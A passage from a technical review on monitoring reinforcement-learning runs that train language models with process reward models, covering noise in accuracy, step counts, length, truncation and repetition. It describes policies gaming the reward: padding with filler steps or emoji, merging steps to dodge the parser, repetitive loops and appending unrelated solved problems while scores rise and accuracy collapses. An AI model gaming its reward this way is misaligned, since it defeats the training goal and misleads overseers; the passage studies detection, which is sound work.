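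Using the same problems at every checkpoint makes changes in accuracy easier to detect, because most problems have the same result from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose that, of 500 problems, 30 go from right to wrong between two checkpoints and 15 go from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 3 points. The standard error of that change depends only on the problems that switched, and it is 1.3 points rather than the 2.5 points expected with different problems at each checkpoint. A 3-point fall can therefore be distinguished from noise, although it would be too small to do so using the standard errors in the table.

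Sampling more answers per problem also helps. With 16 answers to each of 30 AIME problems, the error from random sampling is at most 1.8 points when accuracy is 20%. That is precise enough to tell whether the policy has got worse at those problems, although 30 problems are still not a good sample of mathematics.

Frequent evaluation increases the risk of false alarms. Noise alone produces a fall beyond the 1.96 threshold about one time in forty, so a 500-step run evaluated every ten steps, with 50 evaluations in total, would average roughly one false alarm even if accuracy were perfectly steady. Waiting for a second low reading removes most of these but delays detection by ten steps. An average of several earlier readings is a safer reference point than the highest one, which is probably high partly by luck.

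Published comparisons often rest on differences that would count as noise by these calculations. Cheng and colleagues report that adding the success reward on a tenth of the problems raised their best policy's average over five benchmarks to 53.3%. They print 49.3% for the PRM alone, but its five scores average 48.3%. Nearly all of the gap comes from AMC23, where the scores are 82.5% with the success reward and 60.0% without it. Scores on AMC23 move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems, so the difference is nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the averages are 46.0% with the success reward and 45.4% without it.

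Averaging benchmarks of unequal size makes the sampling error worse. Rahman and colleagues track the mean of three accuracies, on MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems) and on the AIME papers of 2024 and 2025. Each AIME paper counts as much as MATH-500 despite having only 30 problems. At the accuracies their best policy reached, the standard error of the mean is about 3.7 points, twice that of MATH-500 alone. Training with their generative PRM beat training on known answers by 3.1 points on this measure. It also scored higher on all six of their benchmarks, which is better evidence of an advantage than the size of the gap.

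These figures describe the error in testing one policy, and repeating the whole training run adds further variation. In one of Tan and colleagues' configurations, the scores from three runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 5.1 points on AIME 2024 and 1.0 on MATH-500, even though training rewarded only correct answers and the models attempted each test problem four times.

### Runs in which the curves separated

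The earliest recorded divergence between the process score and held-out accuracy occurred in the runs where Cheng and colleagues summed the step scores. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy averaged around 30% on the five benchmarks, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model. Adding the success reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

When the minimum replaced the sum, the same PRM helped at first. The 7-billion-parameter policy's best checkpoint averaged 48.3%, the same as a policy trained on correct answers alone, and runs that used the PRM reached a given MATH-500 accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. But around step 270, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the process score rose. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone, and they attribute it to the empty and irrelevant replies that the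 minimum rewards.

The fall at step 270 occurred on the training problems, so overfitting is an unlikely cause. Because it came so late, 200 healthy steps don't guarantee that the next 100 will be healthy, and monitoring has to continue throughout training.

Tiwari and colleagues report a larger gap. They trained a general-purpose policy with 1.5 billion parameters on the AIME 2024 problems, using GRPO with PRM scores as the only reward. With a Skywork PRM of the same size, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy went to 0%.

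The accuracy evidence in this comparison is weak. One AIME problem out of 30 is 3.3%, so the peak amounts to about one problem. If the policy's true accuracy had stayed at 3% throughout, a test with one answer per problem would still show 0% about 40% of the time. The test problems were also the training problems, so neither curve measures held-out performance. Accuracy would look flat whether the policy's reasoning got worse or better, because a policy this weak has almost no accuracy to lose and could write many more correct steps without ever reaching a correct final answer.

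The level of the Skywork reward is much better evidence. That PRM estimates the chance of success, so scores above 0.8 imply that more than 80% of attempts should succeed, but the policy got at most 4% right. Noise in a 30-problem test cannot explain that gap. The PRM had become badly wrong about the text it was scoring, whatever the policy had learned. Tiwari and colleagues also rephrased the solutions to measure how much of the reward came from style. Testing whether such training damages a small policy requires easier problems. Cheng and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had extra mathematical training, started at 13.3% on AIME 2024 and 61.4% on MATH-500, so only MATH-500 leaves much room for a decline.

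Tan and colleagues provide the fullest set of curves, but the model they call a PRM scores whole solutions rather than steps. It is a 20-billion-parameter language model that reads each solution alongside a reference solution and gives it 0, 0.5 or 1. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy and tested the policy on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems. The policy scored 32.8% on this set before training.

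When the judge's score was the only reward, accuracy rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps, then fell to 29.6% by step 600 and 2.4% by step 700, while the reward approached its maximum. If accuracy declined steadily between steps 300 and 600, it would have dropped 5 points by about step 400, giving about 200 steps of warning before the final collapse. The warning may have been shorter, because Tan and colleagues describe a plateau before the decline.

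The judge's scores matched the majority verdict of three human markers on 91.2% of 500 MATH-500 solutions by the untrained model. Training then moved the policy toward solutions unlike those 500, so the early agreement is weak evidence that the judge remains accurate. This is a reason to repeat the AUC or a human check on later checkpoints.

### Falls in accuracy without exploitation

Tan and colleagues also trained a policy with rewards based only on whether its answers were right, so there was no judge to exploit. Accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and then fell to 43.0% by step 1090. Accuracy can therefore fall without PRM exploitation.

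Their explanation is that GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when all eight solutions earn the same reward. As the policy improved, the share of solutions with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. This explains why accuracy would stop rising, but not obviously why it would fall, since a solution with zero advantage doesn't push the policy in either direction. Part of the 3.3-point fall may also be because chance inflated the peak, which is the highest of about a hundred readings.

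Two combined rewards avoided the collapse. Multiplying the success reward by the judge's score gives wrong answers zero reward, and accuracy peaked at 46.7%, no better than rewarding right answers alone. The other method, PAPO, adds two advantages, one comparing right with wrong answers across the whole group and one comparing the judge's scores among the right answers only. If four of eight solutions are right, with scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, their total advantages are +2, +2, 0 and 0, and each wrong solution gets −1. A wrong solution cannot gain from a high score, and the judge still provides a signal when all eight are right. PAPO reached 51.3% accuracy.

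To check that the results depended on the judge's scores, Tan and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers or with the length of the solution, keeping the success reward throughout.

| Signal added to the success reward | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at step 1090 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Judge's score, among right answers | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random score with three levels, among right answers | 42.4% | 37.4% |
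| Random score with five levels, among right answers | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| Length, among right answers | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Length, among all answers | 43.1% | 1.7% |

The rows with random scores are the most informative for interpreting a training curve. No policy can learn to raise a random score, so there was nothing to exploit, yet accuracy still fell by 4 to 5 points from its peak. A slow decline of that size over several hundred steps is therefore weak evidence of exploitation. In the last row, accuracy fell by 41 points, about as much as in the run trained on the judge alone.

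The process score during the fall in accuracy is the better guide to the cause. Under exploitation, it keeps rising while accuracy drops, as at step 270 in Cheng and colleagues' run. When the optimiser or the answer checker is at fault, the process score usually falls too. This fits the collapse at step 365 of a different run by Cheng and colleagues, in which rewards and accuracy dropped together. A control run that rewards only correct answers, with all other settings equal, shows how much decline to expect without the PRM.

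### Rises in accuracy that the reward did not cause

If accuracy rises along with the process score, the PRM may still not be teaching the policy mathematics, because accuracy can rise even when rewards are random. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with random rewards, and the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding right answers raised it by 29.1 points.

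Part of the gain seems to come from a low starting point. The untrained model scored 49.4% in those experiments, and random rewards raised it to about 71%. Cheng and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 71.8%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, identify the chat template as a likely reason. This is fixed text that developers often put around a problem to mark it as a user's message. The untrained Qwen models had not learned to work with a template and scored much lower with one. Much of the mathematical model's apparent gain from training restored the accuracy it already had without the template.

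Wu and colleagues argue that the rest is largely memory. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases, and it gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, a model from Meta, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench that came out after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures dropped to 0.0% and 2.0%. The contamination differs from one benchmark to another, as the share of exact completions shows:

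| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

They then repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which no model can have seen. Rewarding right answers produced steady gains beyond the untrained model's limits. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the policy.

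Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the effect and that Qwen's general strength in mathematics does not. The first claim is plausible, but their experiment does not settle the second. Evaluating a long arithmetic expression is very different from solving a competition problem, so a habit that helps with MATH-500 might not help with arithmetic, even if no memory were involved. Contamination also cannot be sufficient, because the instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model gained little from random rewards. After Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 113,000 worked solutions in a fixed format, random rewards left its average accuracy flat at 29.67%. Any memorised problems were presumably still in the model, but the training had removed the mismatch between the model and the format.

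A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to GRPO's limit on how far an update can shift a token's probability. If the limit is 1.2 times the old value, a token that starts at 0.1 reaches it at 0.12, while a token that starts at 0.9 never reaches it because probabilities can't exceed 1. The limit therefore restrains rare choices more than common ones, so training can strengthen whatever the model already does often, even when the reward carries no information. Qwen models often reason by writing code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, code appeared in about 65% of solutions before training on spurious rewards and in over 90% afterwards, and its use tracked MATH-500 accuracy during training.

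The dispute has continued. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes updates under random rewards as mainly changing the policy's entropy, or how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. It warns that a policy with lower entropy can also settle on poor solutions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues for memorisation and looks for layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. It treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. This test partly assumes its conclusion, because a model that had learned something would also turn wrong answers into right ones.

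Whichever explanation is right, accuracy on a familiar benchmark can rise by 20 points under a reward that contains no information. So if the process score and held-out accuracy rise together, that is weaker evidence for a PRM than a divergence between them would be against it. This applies to much of the evidence on PRM training, because Cheng et al., Tiwari et al., Rahman et al. and Tan et al. all trained Qwen models.

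Several checks make held-out accuracy easier to interpret. Testing the untrained policy with and without the chat template, and using the better result as the baseline, excludes gains that come only from format. Cutting test problems short, as Wu and colleagues did, reveals which ones the model has memorised. A control run with random rewards shows how much accuracy rises without the PRM. The test problems should also be newer than the base model, but this makes a large test set harder to assemble. Among the benchmarks that looked uncontaminated for Qwen2.5, AIME 2025 has 30 problems and LiveMathBench has 100. Even with 100 problems, the standard error at 20% accuracy is 4 percentage points.

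### When no answers are known

PRMs are most attractive for problems without known answers, where this comparison is hardest to make. The closest substitute is to measure accuracy on a small set of similar problems that do have answers. Cheng and colleagues had answers for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems in the mixed runs, and a held-out set of that size would give a standard error below 2 percentage points. This substitute works only if the policy behaves similarly on problems with and without answers. If the problems without answers are harder, exploitation may well start on those problems, because the policy has fewer ways to raise its score through correct reasoning.

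A generator like the one from Wu and colleagues can supply unlimited new problems and compute their answers. It covers only mathematics that a program can both pose and solve, so a fall in accuracy on these problems would be a serious warning, but steady accuracy would be only mildly reassuring.

Agreement among the policy's own answers is an unreliable substitute for an answer key. Rahman and colleagues used it as a reward, treating the most common answer among 16 solutions to each problem as correct. Accuracy at first kept pace with training on real answers, then collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. A monitor based on agreement would have shown near-perfect results at that point. Using agreement only as a monitor removes the direct incentive to inflate it, but agreement will still be high if the policy collapses onto one stock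 reply.

A second PRM that takes no part in training can rescore the solutions. If the training PRM's scores rise and the second PRM's do not, the policy is probably exploiting a weakness specific to the training PRM. The two PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues tested had different weaknesses, which is encouraging, but rescoring will not reveal a weakness that the training PRM and the second PRM share.

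People can also mark solutions by hand. Rahman and colleagues marked 75 solutions, containing 788 steps, to check their PRM's training labels. With 75 solutions per checkpoint and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5.8 points, so a change between two checkpoints must be about 16 points or more to be distinguished from noise. That sample is too small to detect a slow decline but large enough to detect a collapse like those Cheng and colleagues reported at step 25 and Tan and colleagues reported at step 700. The markers should mark solutions from before and after the scores rose, in random order and without seeing the process scores.

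## Reading changes in the number of steps

The number of steps in a response can give a warning of exploitation without an answer key, and it is much less noisy than accuracy. Suppose a policy's solutions average 8 steps, with a standard deviation of 4. With 64 problems and eight solutions to each, the standard error of the average is between 0.2 and 0.5 steps, depending on how alike the solutions to one problem are. A jump in the average from 8 to 10 would stand out within a single training step. Its cause is harder to identify, because careful reasoning, padding and a change of layout can all produce the same jump.

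### What to log

The step count is most useful alongside the number of tokens per step. The table shows how both change when a policy alters a hypothetical solution of eight 40-token steps.

| What the policy does | Steps | Tokens per step | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the original solution | 8 | 40 | 320 |
| Splits every step in two | 16 | 20 | 320 |
| Adds 24 filler steps of 3 tokens | 32 | 12 | 392 |
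| Adds 8 easy steps of 40 tokens | 16 | 40 | 640 |
| Merges everything into one step | 1 | 320 | 320 |
| Replies "Thank you." | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Splitting and easy padding both double the step count, but only splitting shortens the steps. A count of one can mean either a full solution without breaks or a reply that ignores the problem, and the number of tokens per step shows which it is. Step count and tokens per step cannot distinguish easy padding from longer reasoning, because eight useful steps of 40 tokens would give the same figures as eight useless ones.

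When tags mark the steps, it is best to leave the tags out of the count of tokens per step, since every split adds another pair. The averaging method also matters when only a few responses change. If one response has 20 steps of 20 tokens and another has a single step of 400, dividing all the tokens by all the steps gives 38 tokens per step, which mostly hides the merged response. Averaging the two responses' own ratios gives 210. The share of responses with exactly one step is a simpler early sign of merging.

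Both numbers need separate curves for right and wrong answers, as Cheng and colleagues do for several of their metrics. Suppose right answers average 8 steps and wrong ones 14 throughout training. As accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, the overall average falls from 11.6 steps to 9.8, only because more of the solutions are right. If accuracy dropped to 10% for an unrelated reason, the average would rise to 13.4 and look like step inflation.

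Even with separate curves, the average number of steps in right answers can rise without any change in how the policy writes each solution, because an improving policy starts to solve harder problems, which take more steps. The cleanest comparison uses only the held-out problems that the policy solved at both checkpoints. If the policy takes twice as many steps on those problems at the later checkpoint, their difficulty cannot be the reason.

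### Padding with a summed reward

Gao and colleagues reported the first detailed case of step inflation under a PRM in 2024. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The first run used only the success reward. The second added an outcome reward model's score to it, and the third instead added the sum of a PRM's step scores. Response length and step count were similar in the first two runs but rose markedly in the third.

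The first run is the control, since it shows how much the step count changes when the policy learns from right answers alone. The second run used a learned reward model, so the inflation must come from rewarding individual steps rather than from using a learned model.

As the responses grew, the added steps shrank to single words and even emoji. In the table above, more steps, more tokens and very short steps are the pattern of filler. The solution with a total reward of 146.42 would have had about 1,100 steps if most of them scored 0.13, like the last step that Gao and colleagues show.

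They measured accuracy with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and with sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability.

| Training reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success reward | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Success reward and outcome reward model | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Success reward and PRM, epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
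| Success reward and normalised PRM, epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Success reward and normalised PRM, epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |

One epoch (one pass through the training problems) of training with the PRM more than halved the policy's greedy accuracy, even though the success reward was active throughout.

A run with the normalised PRM, which standardises the step scores as *DeepSeekMath* does, is harder to monitor. After two epochs, its greedy accuracy was 0.9 points below that of the success reward alone, which is about one standard error of the difference on MATH's 5,000 test problems. Its sampled accuracy was 0.1 points higher. An accuracy check at that point would not have revealed a problem, but accuracy dropped sharply from the third epoch and ended at half the untrained policy's level.

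Gao and colleagues describe step counts for the plain PRM and its controls but not for the normalised version, so it is unknown whether the step count would have given an earlier warning there. The count would probably have risen more slowly and less conspicuously, since the normalised version rewards easy steps but not one-word filler.

The damaged policies also differ from the healthy ones in the gap between greedy and sampled accuracy. Greedy accuracy is at least 2.5 points higher for the untrained policy and the three healthy results. It is 3.5 points lower after an epoch with the plain PRM, and no longer higher by the end of the normalised run. This is possibly because a policy that always takes the most likely token cannot leave a loop of filler, whereas random sampling sometimes leaves the loop and reaches an answer. The comparison is worth making because it takes only one extra evaluation,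 although two damaged policies of 1.5 billion parameters are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Inflation with a generative PRM

Rahman and colleagues found step inflation with a larger, 7-billion-parameter policy and a generative PRM. With the formula that combines the fraction of correct steps and the PRM's final verdict, the training reward and the average step count rose together throughout the run.

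This policy did not collapse, as far as the reported results show, unlike the one Gao and colleagues trained. The formula did worse than the three others that Rahman and colleagues tried. Training on the final verdict alone averaged 41.13% across MATH-500 and the two AIME exams. Someone watching only the inflated run might have seen nothing wrong with its accuracy, because the loss shows up only in comparison with other runs.

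The paper prints two solutions to the same problem, which asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy solved it in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70, so this is a small instance of the matched comparison described above.

Rahman and colleagues describe the change as breaking simple operations into excessive sub-steps. Judging by the tokens-per-step measure, splitting appears to be only part of the change. As printed, the first solution has about 1,000 characters and the second about 1,600, so the average step shrank from roughly 54 characters to 42. Splitting alone would have cut it to about 26. Much of the growth is new text that contributes little to the solution, such as "First, we need to understand the problem and the notation used."

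The longer solution also contains a mistake that the shorter one avoids. It lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16, then discards it two steps later because it gives a base that is too small. If the PRM marked only that step as wrong, the fraction of correct steps would be 38/39, or 0.97. One wrong step in 19 would give 0.95, so the longer solution dilutes the error as the formula predicts.

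The step count grew more with Selective Advantage, which updates a step only when the PRM's mark for it agrees with the result for the whole solution. When Rahman and colleagues ran it without a penalty on steps, the count kept growing throughout training. They attribute this to the PRM missing errors in long solutions, so a third quantity is worth logging, the share of steps that the PRM marks wrong in solutions with wrong answers. If this share falls while the step count rises, the PRM is probably missing more of the errors.

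Selective Advantage also produced the paper's highest accuracy, 44.0%. That run presumably used the step penalty, which the paper does not define, so the result does not show that unchecked growth in the number of steps is harmless.

### Merging into one step

The opposite change occurred with Global Step-Reward, the $1/K$ formula. Without a step penalty, the average number of steps fell to one after an initial period of training. The policy had learned to put its entire solution inside a single pair of step tags.

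Rahman and colleagues report that the PRM still tried to divide that text into several steps and usually marked the first of them correct, which was enough for the policy to keep receiving positive advantages. With a generative PRM, it is therefore useful to log both the number of steps the parser finds and the number of verdicts the PRM writes. Both should fall when a solution has genuinely become shorter. If the parser's count drops to one while the PRM continues to write several verdicts, the policy has merged its steps.

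Cheng and colleagues saw the same outcome with a discriminative PRM and the per-step baseline. The policy learned to avoid the double line breaks that their parser used to split solutions into steps.

Their example asks for the length of the median to the base of a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. The response runs to more than a dozen lines with no blank line between them, so the parser counts one step. The response correctly states that the median is also the triangle's height, which would give the right answer of 30 by Pythagoras' theorem. But it then places the corners at coordinates that don't fit the side lengths and arrives at √545, about 23.3.

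A PRM that scored each line could reward the sound observation and penalise the bad coordinates. When the lines are merged into one step, it gives both a single score. Merging removes the detail that makes a PRM more informative than an outcome reward model, even when accuracy does not change. Merging is also one of the easier exploits to recognise, because a solution to a competition problem rarely needs hundreds of tokens without a break.

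### Runs in which the count and accuracy move together

The number of steps can fall while results improve. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) provides an example from software, where a step is one action by a program-repairing agent rather than a piece of written mathematics. Two runs continue from the same checkpoint with the same overall reward, and one of them also uses process scores for individual steps.

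| Measure | Without process scores | With process scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct repairs in testing | 48.0% | 53.0% |
| Steps per attempt in testing | 23.5 | 17.0 |
| Steps per attempt late in training | 21.2 | 13.9 |
| Tokens per attempt in training | 12,900 | 9,700 |

Merging steps would have reduced their number without changing the number of tokens. Here the tokens fell by a quarter and the tokens per step rose only from about 610 to 700, so the agent did less work per attempt. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because the success rates in the paper suggest about 400 test attempts, which would make the standard error of the difference 3.5 points. Still, there is no sign that taking fewer steps made the agent worse.

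For mathematics, the closest evidence comes from Li, Wang and colleagues in *Step-GRPO* (2026), although they report response length in tokens, not steps. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter policies with a reward that divides a weighted average of the step scores by $\ln(n+e)$, where $n$ is the number of steps. The responses first grew longer and then became shorter, while accuracy improved.

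This formula rewards merging steps. If every step scores 0.9, an eight-step solution earns 0.38 and the same text written as one step earns 0.69. A fall in the number of steps alone would therefore have been suspicious, but merging cannot explain a fall in the number of tokens. The policies may also have merged some steps, but only a step count could show that.

The early growth in length also occurred in a comparison run whose reward used correct answers and response length but no PRM. If the steps in that run stayed about the same size, their number must have risen without any PRM to exploit. None of these studies directly reports step count rising alongside accuracy, so the false alarm rate of this signal is unknown.

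A control run with the success reward alone is as useful for interpreting step counts as it is for accuracy. Suppose the average goes from 8 steps to 11 in the control and from 8 to 20 when the PRM is added. The PRM then accounts for about nine of the 12 extra steps. Those nine could still be useful, and determining whether they are requires comparing accuracy and reading the text.

### How format and parsing change the count

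The parser is a choice, and different choices give different counts for the same text. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments that cut solutions at sentence boundaries, at line breaks or at step tags. (None of the process rewards tried there gave a useful training signal.)

A parser that cuts at double line breaks counts "Subtracting 4 from both sides gives 3x = 15, so x = 5." as one step. If the policy starts to put "3x = 15" on its own line, with a blank line above and below, the parser counts three steps. A solution of eight such sentences then goes from 8 steps to 24, and its tokens per step fall to about a third, exactly as if the policy had split its steps. A parser that cuts at sentence ends counts 8 steps in both versions.

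Headings have a similar effect. Cheng and colleagues print a response with an opening line and seven numbered steps, each with a heading and a paragraph below it. A reader would count seven steps, but if blank lines separate all these parts, a parser that splits at double line breaks would count 15.

Such changes are most likely early in training, when the policy is still learning the required format, and after a change to the prompt or parser. Rahman and colleagues taught their policy to use step tags before reinforcement learning began, so learning the format probably doesn't explain the growth they saw much later.

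However, a change of layout can be a form of splitting. When the reward sums the step scores, displaying equations on separate lines raises the reward without improving the mathematics. If the policy adopts the same layout in the control run, where no reward depends on steps, the PRM probably isn't the cause.

Saving the responses makes it possible to count them again with a second parser. The results separate several cases:

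- If the count at line breaks rises and the number of sentences does not, the policy has split its steps or changed its layout.
- If both rise, it has added text, which may be padding or further reasoning.
- If the count at line breaks drops to one and the number of sentences holds steady, it has merged its steps.
- If both fall, the solutions have become shorter.

The second parser needs checking by hand on a few dozen responses, because decimal points and abbreviations can be mistaken for sentence endings, and many equations have no full stop. If the main parser changes during a run, the steps in earlier responses need to be recounted with the new version. Otherwise, the curve will show a jump caused by the parser rather than by a change in the policy.

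Any parser can also miss text altogether. Rahman and colleagues describe another exploit in which the policy finished its attempt and then appended an unrelated problem with its solution. The appended text in their example has no step tags, so it would not have changed a count of tags.

### When the reward already limits the count

Some methods control the number of steps directly, which makes the count less informative. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a PRM to choose which solutions the policy trains on. It ranks them by average step score, with a penalty for solutions that exceed a set number of steps. The step penalties in Rahman and colleagues' runs presumably have the same purpose.

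A flat step count in such a run shows that the penalty is working, but the policy can still pad its solutions by making each step longer. With a threshold of ten steps, for example, a solution could go from eight steps of 40 tokens to ten steps of 90, nearly tripling its length while adding only two steps. It is therefore important to track tokens per step and total length in these runs.

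## Reading changes in response length, truncation and repetition

If a policy pads its solutions inside existing steps, the step count stays the same but the responses get longer. Response length is easy to record and doesn't require a parser. However, longer responses don't always indicate padding, because policies rewarded only for right answers also often write more as they improve. The truncation rate (the share of responses cut off at the length limit) and a repetition score (how much of a response repeats earlier text) help to distinguish the two cases.

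### Measuring length, truncation and repetition

A few truncated responses can raise the average length even when most responses are no longer than before. For example, if 95% of responses average 1,000 tokens and the other 5% run to a limit of 8,192, the overall average is about 1,360 tokens. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with a success reward and no PRM. They tracked the truncation rate, which they call the clip ratio, separately from the average length of responses that ended normally.

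Response length needs separate curves for right and wrong answers. Wrong answers tend to be longer even without exploitation, because hard problems lead to both longer responses and more errors, and because a response that reaches the length limit before stating an answer counts as wrong. A steady gap between the two curves is therefore normal.

Cheng and colleagues measure repetition by comparing every pair of suffixes in a response, where a suffix is the text from some position to the end. They count how far each pair matches from the start, then add up the counts. In the eight words "so x is 5 so x is 5", the suffixes that begin at the two copies of "so" match for four words. Those that begin at "x" match for three, those at "is" for two and those at "5" for one. No other pair matches, so the total is 10.

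A simple way to scale this total is to divide it by the number of stretches of consecutive words in the text, which is 8 × 9 / 2 = 36. This gives 0.28, the share of stretches that repeat an earlier one. When a stretch has three or more copies, it should count once per extra copy, not once per pair. Cheng and colleagues call a response highly repetitive when its score is above 0.2, but they do not say how they scale the total, so their threshold may not suit this version.

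With this scaling, a response that ends in a looping short phrase scores roughly the square of the fraction that the loop fills. A loop that fills half the response gives a score of about 0.25, and one that fills 40% gives about 0.16, so a threshold of 0.2 would miss the second. Scoring only the last thousand tokens would catch such loops earlier.

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, use a simpler measure, the length of the longest repeated stretch divided by the length of the response. For the eight words above, this ratio is 4/8, or 0.5. One long copied passage, such as a restatement of the question, raises it a lot, while many short repeats scattered through the text barely change it.

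Neither measure detects padding that is new text. Rahman and colleagues saw policies append an already solved problem to a failed attempt. With two of the reward models, training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps while accuracy fell to near zero. The appended solution makes the response longer but need not repeat anything in it.

### A collapse that began in the right answers

Cheng and colleagues provide the most detailed record of these measurements during a failure. In that run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with the minimum form of the process reward at twice its usual weight. A tenth of the problems also had a success reward.

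| Training step | Wrong answers | Right answers | Reward and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 360 | Longer and more repetitive than right answers | None truncated or highly repetitive | No collapse |
| 361 | Length, truncation and repetition start to rise sharply | First truncated and highly repetitive responses | Not yet collapsed |
| 365 | Still rising | Still rising | Sharp drop in both |
| 380 | End of the sharp rise | End of the sharp rise | Already collapsed |

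For 360 steps, long and repetitive wrong answers did no visible harm. They earned no success reward, so that part of the reward did not reinforce them. At step 361, the answer checker began to accept such responses as correct.

For a response to be both right and truncated, it must normally state its answer and then keep writing until it reaches the length limit. A policy that has learned to stop should almost never do this, and here the rate of truncated right answers had been zero since the start of training. If about half of the 512 responses at each step were right, the policy had produced about 90,000 right answers, none of them truncated.

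The warning is hard to see unless the truncation rate is split by correctness. Suppose 300 of 500 responses are right and none of them are truncated, while 10% of the wrong ones are. The overall truncation rate is 4%. If 1% of the right answers then hit the length limit, the overall rate rises to 4.6%, a change smaller than its standard error of about 0.9 points. Among right answers alone, the number truncated rises from zero to three.

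Only four steps passed between the first warning and the collapse. Cheng and colleagues saved checkpoints every 50 steps, so the step 350 checkpoint looks healthy and the next one, at step 400, comes 35 steps after the collapse. Even a held-out evaluation every ten steps would have shown no problem at step 360 and a collapsed policy at step 370. The training responses therefore have to be measured at every step. An automatic rule should pause the run when a correct answer is truncated or highly repetitive, because a person watching a chart is unlikely to react within four steps. Restarting from step 350 would then lose about ten steps of training.

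Cheng and colleagues argue that the repetitive correct answers caused the collapse. The success reward strengthens every token of a correct response, including the loop that follows the answer. If the update weights all tokens equally, one looping response of 8,192 tokens counts as much as about 14 ordinary solutions of 600 tokens. They argue that the PRM did not correct this because its training data contained no such text. The later drop in reward also fits their account, if the policy soon began to loop before reaching an answer.

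The timing alone doesn't prove it, since a policy that is already breaking down for some other reason might also start to repeat itself after its answers. Cheng and colleagues tried an intervention that could have settled this. They gave highly repetitive correct answers a reward of zero, as if they were wrong, but this "does not help much". They attribute this to the policy switching to repetition in near-synonyms, which the score cannot detect. In "so x is 5 hence x equals 5", only the single words "x" and "5" recur, so the score falls from 0.28 to 0.06 although the second half still adds nothing.

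The intervention may have failed because repetitive right answers were still the cause but took a form that was harder to detect, or because they were only a symptom. They are a useful warning in both cases. But the failure is a good reason to keep at least one repetition measure out of the reward, because once training penalises a high score, a low score no longer shows that the text is free of repetition.

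A judge that evaluates meaning may be harder to evade. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related failure outside mathematics, in a model that writes critiques and earns a process reward when they resemble human ones. The paper reports that late in training, responses became far too long and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The model was repeating identical critiques. The fix was to instruct the language model that computes similarity to check first for repeated arguments. In principle, this check can also catch near-synonyms, though the paper describes only identical repeats.

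### Incentives for long wrong answers

Repetition is a crude form of padding. A policy could also write many individually sensible steps and still get the answer wrong, which is more worrying. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, argue that process rewards create an incentive to do this. Their evidence comes from an existing dataset rather than a training run.

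The dataset, VersaPRM, contains about 84,000 responses to 5,750 questions, or about 15 per question. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many subjects besides mathematics. Each line of reasoning is labelled +1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor, and each response is marked for whether its final answer is right. Forbes and colleagues added the line labels to the success reward and found the response with the highest total for each question.

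If a right answer and each good line earn 1, a wrong response with six good lines totals 6 and scores higher than a right response with four good lines, which totals 5. The table gives the share of all responses in each category. The GRM row shows a correction that subtracts a response's average line reward from the reward for each of its lines. ADOPS, a second correction, adjusts the rewards after comparing the totals of right and wrong responses.

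| Reward | Right, with the highest total | Right, with a lower total | Wrong, with the highest total | Wrong, with a lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.8% |
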